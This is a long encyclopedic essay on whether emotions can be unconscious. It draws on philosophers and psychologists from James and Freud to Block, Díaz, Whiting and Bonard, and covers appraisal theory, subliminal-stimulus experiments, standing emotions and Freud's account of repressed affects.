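# Whether emotions must be conscious or can be unconscious

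## Emotion, feeling and the kinds of consciousness

Emotions such as fear, anger, disgust and joy normally come with a conscious experience. Being frightened feels like something, and it feels different from being angry. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether an emotion must have this experience or only usually has it. Some hold that a state is an emotion only if whoever has it consciously feels it, which may be called the feeling requirement. Others hold that fear, anger or pleasure can arise in a person and change their behavior without being felt. The disagreement goes back at least to William James and Sigmund Freud. It also affects practical questions, such as whether a researcher may speak of fear in a rat, which cannot report how it feels.

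People disagree about whether the man in the following case is angry. He is washing up for the third night running. His face is flushed and his jaw is set, he bangs the plates into the rack, and he answers questions in single words. When his wife remarks that he seems angry, he stops to look for anger in himself, finds none, and sincerely says that he is not angry.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, tells a milder version of this story about himself. He concludes that he felt plenty of anger but failed to recognise it, and that his wife reads his face better than he reads his own mind. The philosopher Rodrigo Díaz, in *Against emotions as feelings*, describes a similar case. Two friends are arguing about philosophy when one makes a hurtful remark and apologises. The other accepts the apology and goes on enjoying the conversation, but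 attacks his friend's claims harder and more often than before. When his friend asks whether he is still hurt, he searches himself and finds no bad feeling. He admits that he was probably a bit angry only after his friend goes back over what he has been saying. Unlike Schwitzgebel, Díaz concludes that the man was angry without feeling it.

People who accept the feeling requirement can explain the man at the sink in two ways: he felt angry without noticing, or he was not angry and his flushed face and rough handling of the plates had some other cause. People who reject the requirement can also say that he was angry but felt nothing. In *Consciousness and Emotion*, the philosopher Demian Whiting accepts the requirement and lists many others who do, among them James, the psychologist Gerald Clore, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni. He reads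 Freud as accepting it too, although Freud is famous for his work on the unconscious. He names a smaller group who reject it: the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman with his co-authors, who include the neuroscientist Kent Berridge.

### The parts of an emotional episode

The two sides agree on most of what happens when someone has an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. She takes the bear to be dangerous. Her heart rate and blood pressure rise, her upper eyelids lift and her jaw drops, she is inclined to flee, her attention fixes on the bear, and she has an unpleasant feeling. The psychologist Klaus Scherer sorts such changes into five kinds: appraisals, bodily changes, expressions in the face or voice, urges to act, and feelings.

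An appraisal is an evaluation, often automatic, of how a situation bears on one's concerns. The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the notion in 1960 to explain why the same event frightens one person and leaves another unmoved. She proposed that people assess whether a thing is good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. On her account, people feel fear when they appraise something as bad, possible but not yet present, and hard to avoid, and joy when they appraise something as good, present and easy to keep. Later psychologists added further dimensions, such as who is to blame, to distinguish guilt from other unpleasant emotions.

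Here, a feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion. In everyday English, people often call the emotions themselves "feelings" and ask how someone feels to find out which emotion that person has. Researchers have sometimes blurred the distinction too. Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008) object that models which place emotions on scales of pleasantness and activation generally measure them by asking people how they feel, and so fail to distinguish emotion from feeling. The result for the man at the sink depends on the measure, because a study that counted only self-reports would record no anger.

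All five components seem to be present in an ordinary fit of anger over the dishes. The man thinks it is unfair that the job has fallen to him again, his heart beats faster, his jaw tightens, he wants to snap at someone, and he feels hot and irritable. In the puzzling version of the case, the first four components are present, but it is unclear whether he feels angry. Prinz calls the general question of which components are essential to emotion the "problem of parts". The dispute over unconscious emotion is about whether one of them, the feeling, is essential.

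Scherer defines an emotion as an episode of interrelated, synchronised changes in "all or most" of five bodily and mental subsystems, one for each component of emotion. Read literally, "most" would let an episode count as an emotion without the feeling component. The undergraduate textbook *Psychological Science* is more direct, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on emotion, mood and affect. It lists feelings as one of three components of emotion, alongside physiological change and behaviour, and states that people experience feelings consciously, whereas emotions can also be subconscious.

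Emotions belong to a wider class of states that psychologists call affect. These states have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant. Adding two and two, for example, generally has no valence. Moods are also affective states, but they are usually thought of as longer and more diffuse than emotions and less clearly about anything in particular. The American psychiatric manual of 1980 compared emotions to the weather and moods to the climate. Some researchers count hunger, tiredness and pain as affect but not as emotion, because they arise from inside the body. Usage varies, and the textbook just mentioned uses "emotion" and "affect" interchangeably.

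The difference matters because a person can give one answer about affect and another about emotion. In their introduction to *Emotion and Consciousness*, the editors Barrett, Niedenthal and Winkielman (2005) report that Clore and Barrett allow unconscious affect but not unconscious emotion. Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger, writing in the same book, accept both. Clore also grants that most of the processing behind an emotion is unconscious, so unconscious appraisals are consistent with his view. The editors had asked every contributor to define "emotion" and "consciousness", because researchers who used the words differently seemed to them to "inhabit different planets".

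### Three kinds of consciousness

The word "conscious" needs at least as much care as "emotion". In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a "mongrel" concept, one that lumps several different things together under one name. He compares this to Aristotle's use of one word for both average velocity and velocity at an instant, which led Aristotle into difficulties. Three of the things Block separates are relevant to emotion.

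Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you taste coffee or have a headache. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is offer near-synonyms and point to examples. A feeling, as defined above, is the phenomenally conscious part of an emotion.

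A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, for report and for the control of action. For example, a driver's perception that her fuel gauge is near empty is access conscious because she can use it to work out how far she will get, tell her passenger, and turn in at the next station. There is normally also something it is like to see a fuel gauge, and in daily life the two kinds of consciousness nearly always occur together.

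Block thinks that phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness can occur separately. In an interview with Neil Manson, he gives the example of a refrigerator humming in the background. When the hum stops, a person in the room has the sense of having heard it for some time without noticing. If that impression is right, the person was phenomenally conscious of the hum before it stopped, but its content had not reached their reasoning or speech. Block concedes that the impression may be false, since the sudden change could produce it in someone who had heard nothing earlier.

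In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), Block described access consciousness as availability for use in reasoning and in guiding speech and action. Critics pointed out that availability is only a disposition, a matter of what could happen, whereas an experience is something happening at the time. In response, Block later required that the content actually be broadcast to the systems that reason and control action. The change matters for background noise, because a hum that a person could have noticed at any moment might count as available all along, even though nobody was using it.

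Reflective consciousness is noticing or thinking about a state one is in. Someone who has been short with colleagues all morning and then thinks "I'm in a foul mood" has become reflectively conscious of the mood. Block calls this monitoring consciousness and distinguishes it from access with an example of two people deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill runs outside the window. At noon one of them may realise that there is, and has been, a noise, which is access to the sound. Or she may realise that she has been hearing a noise, which is also a thought about her own experience. Block finds it plausible that dogs and infants have pains without thinking about them, which would be phenomenal consciousness without reflection.

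Not everyone accepts that these kinds of consciousness can occur separately. Díaz notes that, according to higher-order theories, a state is phenomenally conscious only if another mental state is about it, and that global workspace theory equates phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness.

The man at the sink denies being angry and does not judge himself to be, so if he is angry, he lacks reflective consciousness of it. He also seems to lack access consciousness of it, because he looked for the anger and could not report it. His banging of the plates is consistent with this, because Block requires that access-conscious content be available for "rational" control of action. The word "rational" is meant to exclude cases such as blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field yet often guess correctly what is there.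 Anger might move the man's hands in a similarly automatic way without his being able to reason from it. None of this settles whether the anger was phenomenally conscious, which is all that the feeling requirement concerns. Writers who speak of "unconscious emotion" do not always mean that the emotion lacks phenomenal consciousness.

### Three families of theory

Theories of emotion fall roughly into three groups, according to the component each treats as central. Feeling theories identify emotions with conscious experiences of a distinctive kind. The best known is James's, which holds that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. All feeling theories imply that emotions must be felt, and critics count this against them. In *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel lists their supposed inability to accommodate unconscious emotions as one of the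 two drawbacks that people consider fatal to them.

Evaluative theories treat appraisal as central to emotion. The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that being angry with someone is, roughly, judging that he has wronged you. Most philosophers think a person can make a judgment without any special feeling, so these theories tend to allow for unfelt emotions. Prinz's version also allows for them, because it takes emotions to be perceptions of bodily changes that also represent things such as danger or loss, and on the usual view perception can be conscious or unconscious. But many psychologists treat the appraisal as the cause of an emotion and give a separate account of the emotion itself. Clore, with Andrew Ortony and Allan Collins, takes emotions to be feelings caused by beliefs, so he can be both an appraisal theorist and a leading defender of the feeling requirement.

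Motivational theories start from the urge to act. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in the 1890s that when we call someone angry we chiefly mean that he "has assumed a readiness to act in certain ways", rather than that a certain feeling occupies his consciousness. Motivational theorists also tend to allow unfelt emotions, though they disagree among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, for whom emotions cause states of readiness that the person may or may not feel, with Deonna and Teroni, for whom an emotion is the felt readiness itself. In work from 2015 onwards, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux assigns the motivational side of some basic emotions to what he calls survival circuits and uses words such as "fear" only for conscious feelings, which he did not do in 1996.

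## Different things meant by an unconscious emotion

An "unconscious emotion" may mean any of six things: an emotion whose cause the person does not know, one that arises from an unconscious appraisal, one the person feels but mistakes for something else, one the person feels without noticing, a standing emotion such as a resentment lasting years, or one the person does not feel at all. The philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis (2007) warns in *The case against unconscious emotions* that researchers use the phrase in several senses and so may misunderstand each other. Only an unfelt emotion contradicts the feeling requirement outright. Standing emotions also contradict it if they really are emotions, which many philosophers deny.

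Hatzimoysis tries to be fair to his opponents by adopting their meaning. He says a person has an unconscious emotion when we can attribute to her the experience of an emotion of which she is not aware. This wording is ambiguous. If "experience" means that the emotion feels like something to her, she feels it without noticing. But if "not aware" means that it feels like nothing to her, she doesn't feel it at all.

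### Unnoticed causes and unconscious appraisals

People often feel an emotion without knowing what brought it on. Smith (2020) gives a typical report in *The Three-Process Model of Implicit and Explicit Emotion*: "I feel anxious, and my heart is racing, but I don't know why." Smith and Lane (2016) describe a variant in *Unconscious emotion*, in which someone sees a desk and becomes sad. She is conscious of the desk and of the sadness, but does not realise that the desk caused the sadness. Past learning can have this effect, as when someone feels uncomfortable whenever he enters a certain room because he has unknowingly come to associate it with something unpleasant. Smith cites experiments in which animals acquired fears and taste aversions under general anaesthesia, when they could not have consciously perceived what they were learning about.

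A person who feels anxious without knowing why still feels anxious. Hatzimoysis points out more generally that having a conscious experience does not require knowing its causes. An emotion with an unknown cause is therefore no exception to the claim that emotions must be felt.

The appraisal that sets off an emotion can also be unconscious. The philosopher Constant Bonard argues in *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* (2024) that it is unconscious in every normally elicited emotion. He relies on current appraisal theories, which hold that the mind takes less than a quarter of a second to assess how relevant an event is to a person's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, whether the person expected it, who caused it and how well the person can cope with it.

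Bonard points out that people are not conscious of going through such a list. Someone who has just solved a hard mathematical problem may think how awesome it is to have solved it, but it does not seem to her that she first established that the event mattered to her, was unexpected and was her own doing. Bonard allows that her conscious thought may partly reflect the appraisal, but he holds that the appraisal came earlier and was not accessible to her. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which activity associated with slower, conscious appraisals always came with activity associated with fast, automatic ones.

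Bonard then argues that these unconscious appraisals represent things as good or bad. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state represents a property if its function is to indicate that property. The appraisal in fear meets this condition because its function is to indicate that something threatens one's safety and will be hard to control, so that the body can prepare to avoid it. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks this condition is too easy to meet, since even plants and bacteria might meet it. For Burge, a state represents something only if it is accurate or inaccurate in its own right and scientists need to mention this in their explanations. Bonard replies that appraisals meet these conditions too. People can fear a snake, a cliff, an explosion or a financial crisis, which don't look or sound alike, and psychologists explain the common response by saying that people appraise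 all of them as threats. Such an appraisal is inaccurate if the thing is harmless. If someone values their safety, an appraisal of a tiger as a threat to it also represents the tiger as bad for them.

The argument works only if appraisal theories are right that an emotion requires answers to the whole list of questions. Someone who thinks the mathematician's conscious thought was enough to trigger her joy would have to reject that part of the theory, and Bonard sees no good way to defend rejecting it.

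Even if he is right, unconscious appraisals are consistent with the feeling requirement, which is why Clore can accept them. Bonard leaves open whether a whole emotion can be unconscious. He also discusses whether an appraisal is part of an emotion or only its cause. If it is a part, every normal emotion has an unconscious part, but the person may still have to feel the emotion for it to count as an emotion. If it is only a cause, the emotion itself may be entirely conscious. Bonard doubts that any argument settles the matter. He counts appraisals as parts because most emotion researchers do, and because he thinks it is better for everyone to use the word "emotion" for the same thing.

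### Emotions that people feel but misidentify

People can also be wrong about which emotion they are feeling, or whether what they feel is an emotion at all. In an example from Díaz, someone feels uneasy because she is afraid of an approaching deadline, but she blames too much coffee. She feels the unease even though she misidentifies it. Díaz adds that people may be unwilling to identify an emotion correctly, for instance because they like to think they are always on top of their work.

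People with alexithymia persistently struggle to identify or describe their own emotions. The philosopher Craig DeLancey took this as evidence for unconscious emotions. Hatzimoysis replies that alexithymic people do experience emotions and can usually report that they are experiencing something, but they cannot categorize the experience as anger or sadness, for example, or work out what caused it. Their difficulty would show that they were unconscious of the emotion only if being conscious of an experience required knowing its cause and being able to put it into words. Hatzimoysis finds both requirements implausible, because everyone has experiences that are hard to describe and nobody concludes that those experiences do not exist.

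Smith and Lane discuss a more complicated case, in which a man they call Walter was mourning Martha, his wife of fifty years. He said he felt grief and sadness, and was angry at "life" because it was unfair that good people die. He had also developed back pain he could not explain. In therapy, someone suggested that he was really angry with Martha for dying. After a long silence Walter wept, then agreed that he had been angry with her and that this did not mean he loved her any less. He left in a better mood and in less pain.

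Smith and Lane say that Walter lacked conscious access to the fact that he was angry with Martha, because that anger conflicted with his values. Whiting answers that a misidentified emotion can still have its usual feeling. Walter's case supports Whiting, because Walter knew from the start that he was angry but was wrong about whom he was angry with. The case is also weak evidence about what he felt before the session, since the explanation came from someone else and Walter might have accepted it because it was moving or consoling.

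Smith and Lane find "unconscious" a confusing word for such cases and often prefer "unrecognized". They point out that a person may be fully conscious of a racing heart or a strong impulse without recognising it as part of an emotion. But they define implicit emotion, the category that interests them, as emotion that a person does not consciously "experience" or "recognize". These are different, since the woman who blames the coffee experiences her fear without recognising it. Someone can also feel an emotion without attending to it at all, as Schwitzgebel thinks he did with his anger over the dishes. None of these people is a counterexample to the feeling requirement. Díaz's friend in the philosophical argument would be one, if Díaz is right that the friend was angry and felt no anger.

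### What experiments with unseen pictures can establish

Much of what psychologists call research on unconscious emotion uses subliminal stimuli, such as pictures shown too briefly to be seen consciously. In an influential experiment that Bonard describes, Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed people pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms for 20 or 30 thousandths of a second. The participants did no better than chance at saying which kind of picture they had seen. Yet those shown snakes and spiders reported feeling more negative, more aroused and less in control than the others. Bonard infers that they unconsciously appraised the animals as bad. The experiment is good evidence for unconscious causes and unconscious appraisals, but it is no evidence for unfelt emotions, because the participants said they felt something.

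Other studies leave the question open because the researchers didn't ask participants how they felt. According to Díaz, researchers can show that someone has an unfelt emotion only if the person sincerely denies feeling it and some sign in behaviour or physiology shows that it is there. Many subliminal experiments record only the behavioural or physiological sign. For example, unseen fearful faces increase activity in the amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats, but this doesn't show whether the person felt afraid. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* draws a distinction that applies here, between unconsciously perceiving an emotional stimulus and unconsciously being in an emotional state. Researchers have plenty of evidence that people do the first, but the second is much harder to show.

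Hatzimoysis argues that physiological signs are not enough to show that someone has an unconscious emotion. He considers experiments in which researchers pair a neutral stimulus with a mild electric shock, or hide a picture of a snake or spider behind a neutral one, and later find that the neutral stimulus alone changes how well the participant's skin conducts electricity. Defenders of unconscious emotion say that the participant could not have been conscious of fear in the few milliseconds the picture was shown. Hatzimoysis replies that nobody can experience fear in a few milliseconds, so perhaps there was no fear. If the defenders say that the bodily change is itself proof of fear, they must explain why, since bodily changes can have other causes, as when a draught or a rough jumper makes hair stand on end.

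His point about the milliseconds is weak because a response to a brief picture can last much longer than the picture, and Öhman and Soares's participants reported feelings. His point about bodily changes is stronger. A change in the skin is consistent with fear, surprise or mere alertness, so researchers need signs more specific to an emotion.

Smith describes an experiment in which Yael Zemack-Rugar, James Bettman and Gavan Fitzsimons looked for such signs by showing people subliminal adjectives connected with guilt or sadness. People shown the guilt words became more helpful and less self-indulgent, as guilty people often do, although they reported no change in mood. The sadness words did not have this effect. The design meets both of Díaz's conditions, but Smith concludes only that the participants unconsciously represented the concept of guilt. An active idea of guilt could make people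 more helpful without putting them in a state of guilt, just as reading about hunger need not make anyone hungry. Smith notes that few experiments of this kind exist, whereas many show people feeling emotions whose causes they were unaware of. The experiment that philosophers discuss most, in which unseen faces affected how much people drank, is an attempt to find an emotional state that is itself unconscious.

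### Standing emotions

Standing emotions raise a difficulty that experiments are unlikely to settle. In one of Whiting's examples, Robert is angry all day because he did not get a pay rise he was expecting. He seems to be angry even while he is absorbed in his work and feels no anger. In two other examples, Sebastian is afraid of heights and Joan has loved her partner for many years. Sebastian still fears heights and Joan still loves her partner while they are in a dreamless sleep, but it would be odd to say that they feel these emotions all night without noticing. So if a standing emotion is an emotion, a person can have it without feeling it, and the feeling requirement is false as it stands.

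The usual reply is that a standing emotion is a disposition to have emotions, not an emotion itself. In *Dormant and active emotional states*, the philosopher Rowland Stout (2022) finds this view in almost every philosophical treatment of the subject, going back at least to a psychology manual of 1899. He cites Deonna and Teroni's example of Leonard, who is described as angry with Nina even when she is not there. They say he has an affective disposition. When Nina is absent, he is liable to become angry with her, and on this view he has the emotion only when he is actually angry.

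Whiting supports this reply with an argument about what kind of thing an emotion is. A fit of anger is an episode, with a beginning and an end. If a year-long tendency to have such fits were also anger, anger would be two different kinds of thing, which he thinks philosophers should avoid saying if they can. One way to avoid this is to deny, as Deonna and Teroni do, that the tendency is an emotion.

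Whiting offers a second account, which lets him keep saying that Robert is angry all day. He distinguishes an emotion from having that emotion, and compares emotions to the alarm calls of birds. A sleeping bird has an alarm call because it will make a certain sound when it meets danger, but the call itself is the sound, which the bird is not making while it sleeps. Similarly, Robert has his anger all day because he will get worked up whenever he thinks about the pay rise, but the anger itself consists of the angry feelings he has at those moments. On this account, Robert can be angry all day without any of his anger being unfelt.

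Díaz objects that defenders of the feeling requirement have not justified calling standing emotions mere dispositions. They cannot argue that standing emotions fail to be emotions because people do not feel them, since whether an emotion must be felt is the question in dispute. Ordinary speech does not support them either, since people readily say that they have feared or admired something for years, and they use the same words for a passing fear and a lasting one. Díaz concludes that the only reason to prefer the disposition view is to save the feeling requirement.

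That conclusion goes too far. Prinz holds the disposition view, as Díaz himself records, but rejects the feeling requirement, so he cannot have adopted the view to save that requirement. Whiting's argument does not depend on the requirement either. Its premises are that all emotions are the same kind of thing and that some are episodes. But emotions would also all be the same kind of thing if they were all dispositions.

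Stout argues that dormant and active anger are the same state. He imagines a father who is angry with his son for crashing the car. The father is calmly feeding the cat when something reminds him of the crash, and he jumps up and down on his hat. His anger is dormant while he feeds the cat and active while he jumps on the hat. Stout compares it to the conductivity of a copper wire, which the wire has before anyone connects a battery and keeps while the current flows. He also rejects the usual view that standing anger is a disposition to become angry. A fragile glass is disposed to shatter, not to become fragile. Likewise, the father is already angry, and what he is disposed to do is shout and stamp.

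Stout agrees that people also have dispositions to become angry, but he considers these to be traits, such as irascibility, and criticises Deonna and Teroni for grouping Leonard's anger with them. Othello's tendency to become jealous easily is a trait, while his jealousy of Desdemona is an emotion, which he has even when he is asleep. This distinction counts against treating Leonard's anger with Nina like a quick temper.

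Richard Wollheim argued that dormant and active anger are different states because only active anger feels like something. Stout replies that the same state could feel like something at some times and not at others. He concedes that this reply is not open to philosophers who believe that what makes a state conscious is part of the state's own nature, since on their view a felt state and an unfelt one cannot be the same. It is open to those who think a state becomes conscious through something outside it, such as a further thought about it. Whether Robert's anger at his desk is the same state as his anger when he broods therefore depends partly on which theory of consciousness is right.

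Philosophers usually call a mental state occurrent when it is going on now, and they commonly assume either that occurrent states are the conscious ones or that standing states are the dispositions. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects both assumptions. As Díaz explains, he thinks that only occurrent states can influence behaviour, and there is good evidence that some unconscious states do so. And an episode of fear, which is plainly occurrent, disposes a person to have gloomy thoughts and urges to escape. Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active, meaning that some of their properties are changing, and that standing states are inactive. Díaz compares them to active and inactive volcanoes.

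Díaz thinks an inactive resentment can still be an emotion, just as an inactive volcano is still a volcano. Bartlett's distinction allows for this view but does not establish it. Someone could agree that Robert's anger is inactive while he works and still reserve the word "anger" for when it is active. Stout also thinks Bartlett is wrong to treat an active state as a process. For Stout, jumping on the hat is a process that expresses the father's anger, and the anger is the state he is in while he does it.

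A defender of the feeling requirement could accept that standing emotions are emotions and apply the requirement only to episodes. Robert could then be angry while he works without feeling it, but he could not have a fit of anger without feeling it. Most of the dispute would remain. The man at the sink is banging plates, so if he is angry, he is having an episode of anger, and the two sides would still disagree about whether he must feel it.

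| What "unconscious emotion" means | Example | Does it conflict with the feeling requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not know what caused the emotion | Someone feels anxious in a certain room and cannot say why | No |
| The appraisal behind the emotion is unconscious | A mathematician feels joy without having consciously assessed her success on each point | No |
| The person feels the emotion but misidentifies it | Someone afraid of a deadline blames her unease on coffee | No |
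| The person feels the emotion but does not notice it | Schwitzgebel's anger over the dishes, as he describes it | No |
| It is a standing emotion | Joan loves her partner while she is in dreamless sleep | Only if a standing emotion is itself an emotion and its owner can have it while feeling nothing; a requirement limited to episodes would survive |
| The emotion is unfelt | Díaz's friend is angry during the argument but feels no anger, as Díaz describes him | Yes |

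## Freud on why affects cannot strictly be unconscious

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, argued in his essay "The Unconscious" (1915) that although ideas can be unconscious, emotions strictly speaking cannot. Yet psychoanalysts often say that a patient hates his father, or is burdened by guilt, without knowing it, which seems to describe an unfelt emotion.

Freud wrote that awareness is "of the essence of an emotion", which seemed to rule out unconscious emotions, feelings and affects (his term for roughly what others call emotions). But he admitted that analysts regularly spoke of unconscious love, hate and anger, and could not avoid even the strange phrase "unconscious consciousness of guilt". The philosopher Michael T. Michael (2020), in *Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy*, cites passages from 1900 to 1933 in which Freud refers to unconscious emotions. Freud therefore had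 to explain what analysts were describing, if not unfelt emotions.

Wakefield (1991), in *Why Emotions Can't Be Unconscious*, calls Freud's position essentialism. A thing's essence is what it must have to be that kind of thing, as a triangle must have three sides. If awareness is essential to emotion, then a state that a person is unaware of cannot be hatred.

It is odd that Freud accepted this premise about emotions, because he rejected his critics' similar premise about the mind as a whole. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), he complains that people educated in philosophy find the idea of an unconscious mental state absurd and think logic alone refutes it. He replies that consciousness is a quality a mental state may have or lack, and that his critics would know this if they had studied hypnosis and dreams. He needed a reason to treat emotions differently from ideas, and he found one in his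 theory of mental energy.

### Why repressed ideas persist and repressed affects do not

Freud thought that people know their drives only through the ideas and affects that express them. Repression keeps an idea out of consciousness. Freud believed it differs from ordinary forgetting because a force opposes the idea becoming conscious. Analysts encounter this force as resistance, for example when a patient runs out of things to say just as he approaches the idea.

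For Freud, an idea is basically a memory trace in which the mind has invested energy. His English translator, James Strachey, coined "cathexis" for this investment, though Freud's own word, *Besetzung*, is everyday German. Repression withdraws the investment that would let the idea become conscious, but the trace remains and can keep the energy that the unconscious has invested in it. A repressed idea therefore still exists and has effects.

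Affects are different because Freud took them to be processes of discharge, in which energy is released and the person perceives the final results as feelings. A process exists only while it is going on, so if repression stops the discharge, no affect remains. The unconscious then contains only "a potential beginning which is prevented from developing", whereas a repressed idea still exists there as an idea.

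Suppose a man has repressed his hatred of his brother. On Freud's account, he may still have the idea that his brother cheated him, just as before, but he no longer has the hatred, only something that would become hatred if nothing stopped it.

Natsoulas (1991), in *Freud and consciousness*, reads the 1915 essay as placing emotions and feelings only in what Freud called the perception-consciousness system, and holding that they are always conscious in themselves. On this reading, the unconscious can cause an emotion but cannot contain one. Natsoulas contrasts this view with that of later theorists, including Walter Joffe, Joseph Sandler and himself, who write of unconscious emotions and feelings.

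Some of Freud's contemporaries also thought that emotions had to be conscious, but not always for his reasons. The philosopher Franz Brentano held that all mental phenomena are conscious, so he ruled out unconscious thoughts as well as unconscious emotions. Edmund Husserl held that people can in principle reflect on any of their mental acts, so no emotion could be permanently inaccessible to them. Freud could not use either argument, since he believed in unconscious ideas.

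Theodor Lipps, whom Freud was reading in 1898, held a view closer to Freud's. In a lecture of 1896, Lipps described someone who hears a sentence and at once feels like rejecting it. Past experiences and moral convictions may have produced this reaction without coming to mind, but the feeling of rejection is conscious. On this view, an emotion is a conscious sign of unconscious activity. Freud added the claim that repression keeps some of this activity unconscious.

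### What can happen to an affect under repression

Freud wrote that when repression acts on an idea, the affect connected with it may persist, turn into a different affect, or fail to develop.

If the affect persists, the person feels it but may connect it with the wrong idea. LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010) gives the example of someone who is deeply angry about something trivial at work because he no longer knows what he is really angry about. When an analyst restores the connection, both may say that the anger had been unconscious. In Freud's view, the anger was conscious throughout and only the idea was repressed. Walter, who was angry at "life" until he realised that he was angry with his dead wife, fits this description well.

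Alternatively, the affect may turn into a different one, usually anxiety. Freud's theory does not require the original affect, such as hatred, to persist underneath the anxiety. According to LacanOnline, he thought that a repressed drive has to find a substitute idea in consciousness before an affect acquires its particular quality. A man whose hostility towards his father emerges as a fear of horses would therefore feel fear, without also having an unfelt hatred.

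Finally, repression may prevent the affect from developing at all. Freud considered this the true aim of repression and thought repression incomplete without it. In this case, he accepted the phrase "unconscious affect" as a name for the affect that would otherwise have developed.

None of these outcomes is an unfelt emotion, because the person feels something in the first two and no emotion occurs in the third. But the third raises a difficulty. Analysts use unconscious hatred to explain why patients fall ill, and a hatred that never developed seems unable to cause anything.

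The case of Anna O., a patient Josef Breuer described in his 1895 book with Freud, illustrates the difficulty. While nursing her sick father, she heard dance music and wished she could join the party. Afterwards she coughed whenever she heard music with a strong rhythm. On one later interpretation, she was also angry with her father for keeping her at his bedside, and could not bear to know it. On this reading, repression succeeded only in part, because it stopped her from feeling the anger but left it strong enough to produce symptoms. If so, she was angry without feeling it, which contradicts what Freud said in 1915.

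But the symptoms are weak evidence for this conclusion. Freud could say that Anna O.'s wish to leave the bedside was a repressed idea that persisted and caused the cough. A wish to be elsewhere is not anger, even if it would make many people angry. To show that she was angry without feeling it, an interpreter would need a symptom that the anger explains and the wish does not.

### Unconscious feelings and guilt in 1923

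In *The Ego and the Id*, Freud still regarded "unconscious feelings" as a condensed and not entirely correct expression, but he gave a different account of what it refers to.

He now wrote of a "something" in the mind that becomes conscious as pleasure or unpleasure. It can drive a person to act without the person noticing any compulsion, and it becomes conscious as unpleasure only when an obstacle holds up its discharge. To become conscious, it must reach the system responsible for perception. If its path is blocked, no sensation arises, yet Freud held that the "something" is the same as if the person had felt it.

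He also explained why the analogy between feelings and ideas fails. Before an unconscious idea can become conscious, it needs connecting links, chiefly memories of words. Feelings become conscious directly, without such links, so they have no intermediate stage like that of a name one is not thinking of but could recall at any moment. Someone may put a feeling into words, but the words do not make it conscious.

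In 1923 Freud reached the same verdict on "unconscious feelings" as in 1915, but his reasoning was less secure. In 1915 he treated a suppressed affect as only a potential beginning, whereas in 1923 he treated what lies behind an absent feeling as fully active and already influencing behaviour. This change makes it easier to explain how something unfelt could make a patient ill, but harder to explain why it should not count as an emotion. His view of discharge also changed. In 1915 he held that an affect was a discharge, so blocking the discharge prevented the affect. In 1923 he associated unpleasure with a build-up of energy, and said that an obstacle to discharge is what makes it conscious. He also wrote that pain can remain unconscious, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the next sentence that blocked sensations do not come into being.

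Guilt was the most difficult case for Freud. He reported that in some patients self-criticism and conscience operate unconsciously, and that this forces analysts to speak of an "unconscious sense of guilt" despite their better judgement. He believed such guilt plays a decisive part in many neuroses and greatly obstructs recovery. He also used it in his account of the ego, the organised part of the mind from which repression comes. In a talk in Berlin in 1922, he gave unconscious guilt as one of two facts showing that part of the ego is unconscious.

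If these patients have guilt that they do not feel, Freud contradicted his own premise. But he may have meant something weaker. He said that the activity of criticising oneself is unconscious, and a patient could unconsciously condemn himself, and sabotage his recovery as a result, without being in a state of guilt. This reading makes what Freud wrote in 1923 consistent with what he wrote in 1915, and it fits his evident discomfort with the phrase. Its drawback is that self-criticism alone then explains the patients' behaviour, and "guilt" is merely a convenient name for it.

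### Repressing the awareness of an emotion

Michael argues that an emotion can occur while repression stops the person from becoming conscious of it as an emotion, a possibility that Freud's theory strictly ruled out. Michael treats this as a third kind of defence, between hiding an emotion from other people and preventing it altogether.

To explain how this could happen, he uses the philosopher Robert Roberts's theory that emotions are "concern-based construals". To construe something is to see it as something, as when a person sees an ambiguous drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. A construal need not be a judgement, since someone with a phobia may judge a spider harmless and still see it as threatening. For Roberts, an emotion is a construal shaped by what the person wants or wants to avoid. Being angry with Sally, for instance, is seeing her as to blame for an offence in a matter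 one cares about.

On Roberts's account, a person who feels angry with Sally sees himself as someone who sees her as an offender. This is a second construal, directed at himself, and he can be angry without it. Roberts's "feeling" is therefore closer to reflective consciousness than to the conscious experience of an emotion. A man might be hot, tense and acutely conscious of Sally as an offender, but never see himself as angry with her. He would consciously experience his anger without feeling it in Roberts's sense.

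Michael proposes that repression can block or distort this second construal. The person may then misidentify his emotion or its target, or take the emotion to be someone else's, which psychoanalysts call projection. Or he may have bodily feelings he cannot explain. Michael suggests that the brain may account for such feelings by forming the false belief that the body is ill, and that this belief can then produce symptoms.

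Any such theory has to explain how repression can hide an emotion without an inner censor that recognises the emotion first. Michael's answer relies on the hypothesis that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, corrects its predictions when they fail, and gives different interpretations different weights. If recognising an emotion once led to overwhelming distress, the brain could learn to give that interpretation less weight whenever similar bodily feelings returned. The feelings would continue, but the brain would favour other explanations of them over "I am angry with her". Michael offers this only as a preliminary sketch.

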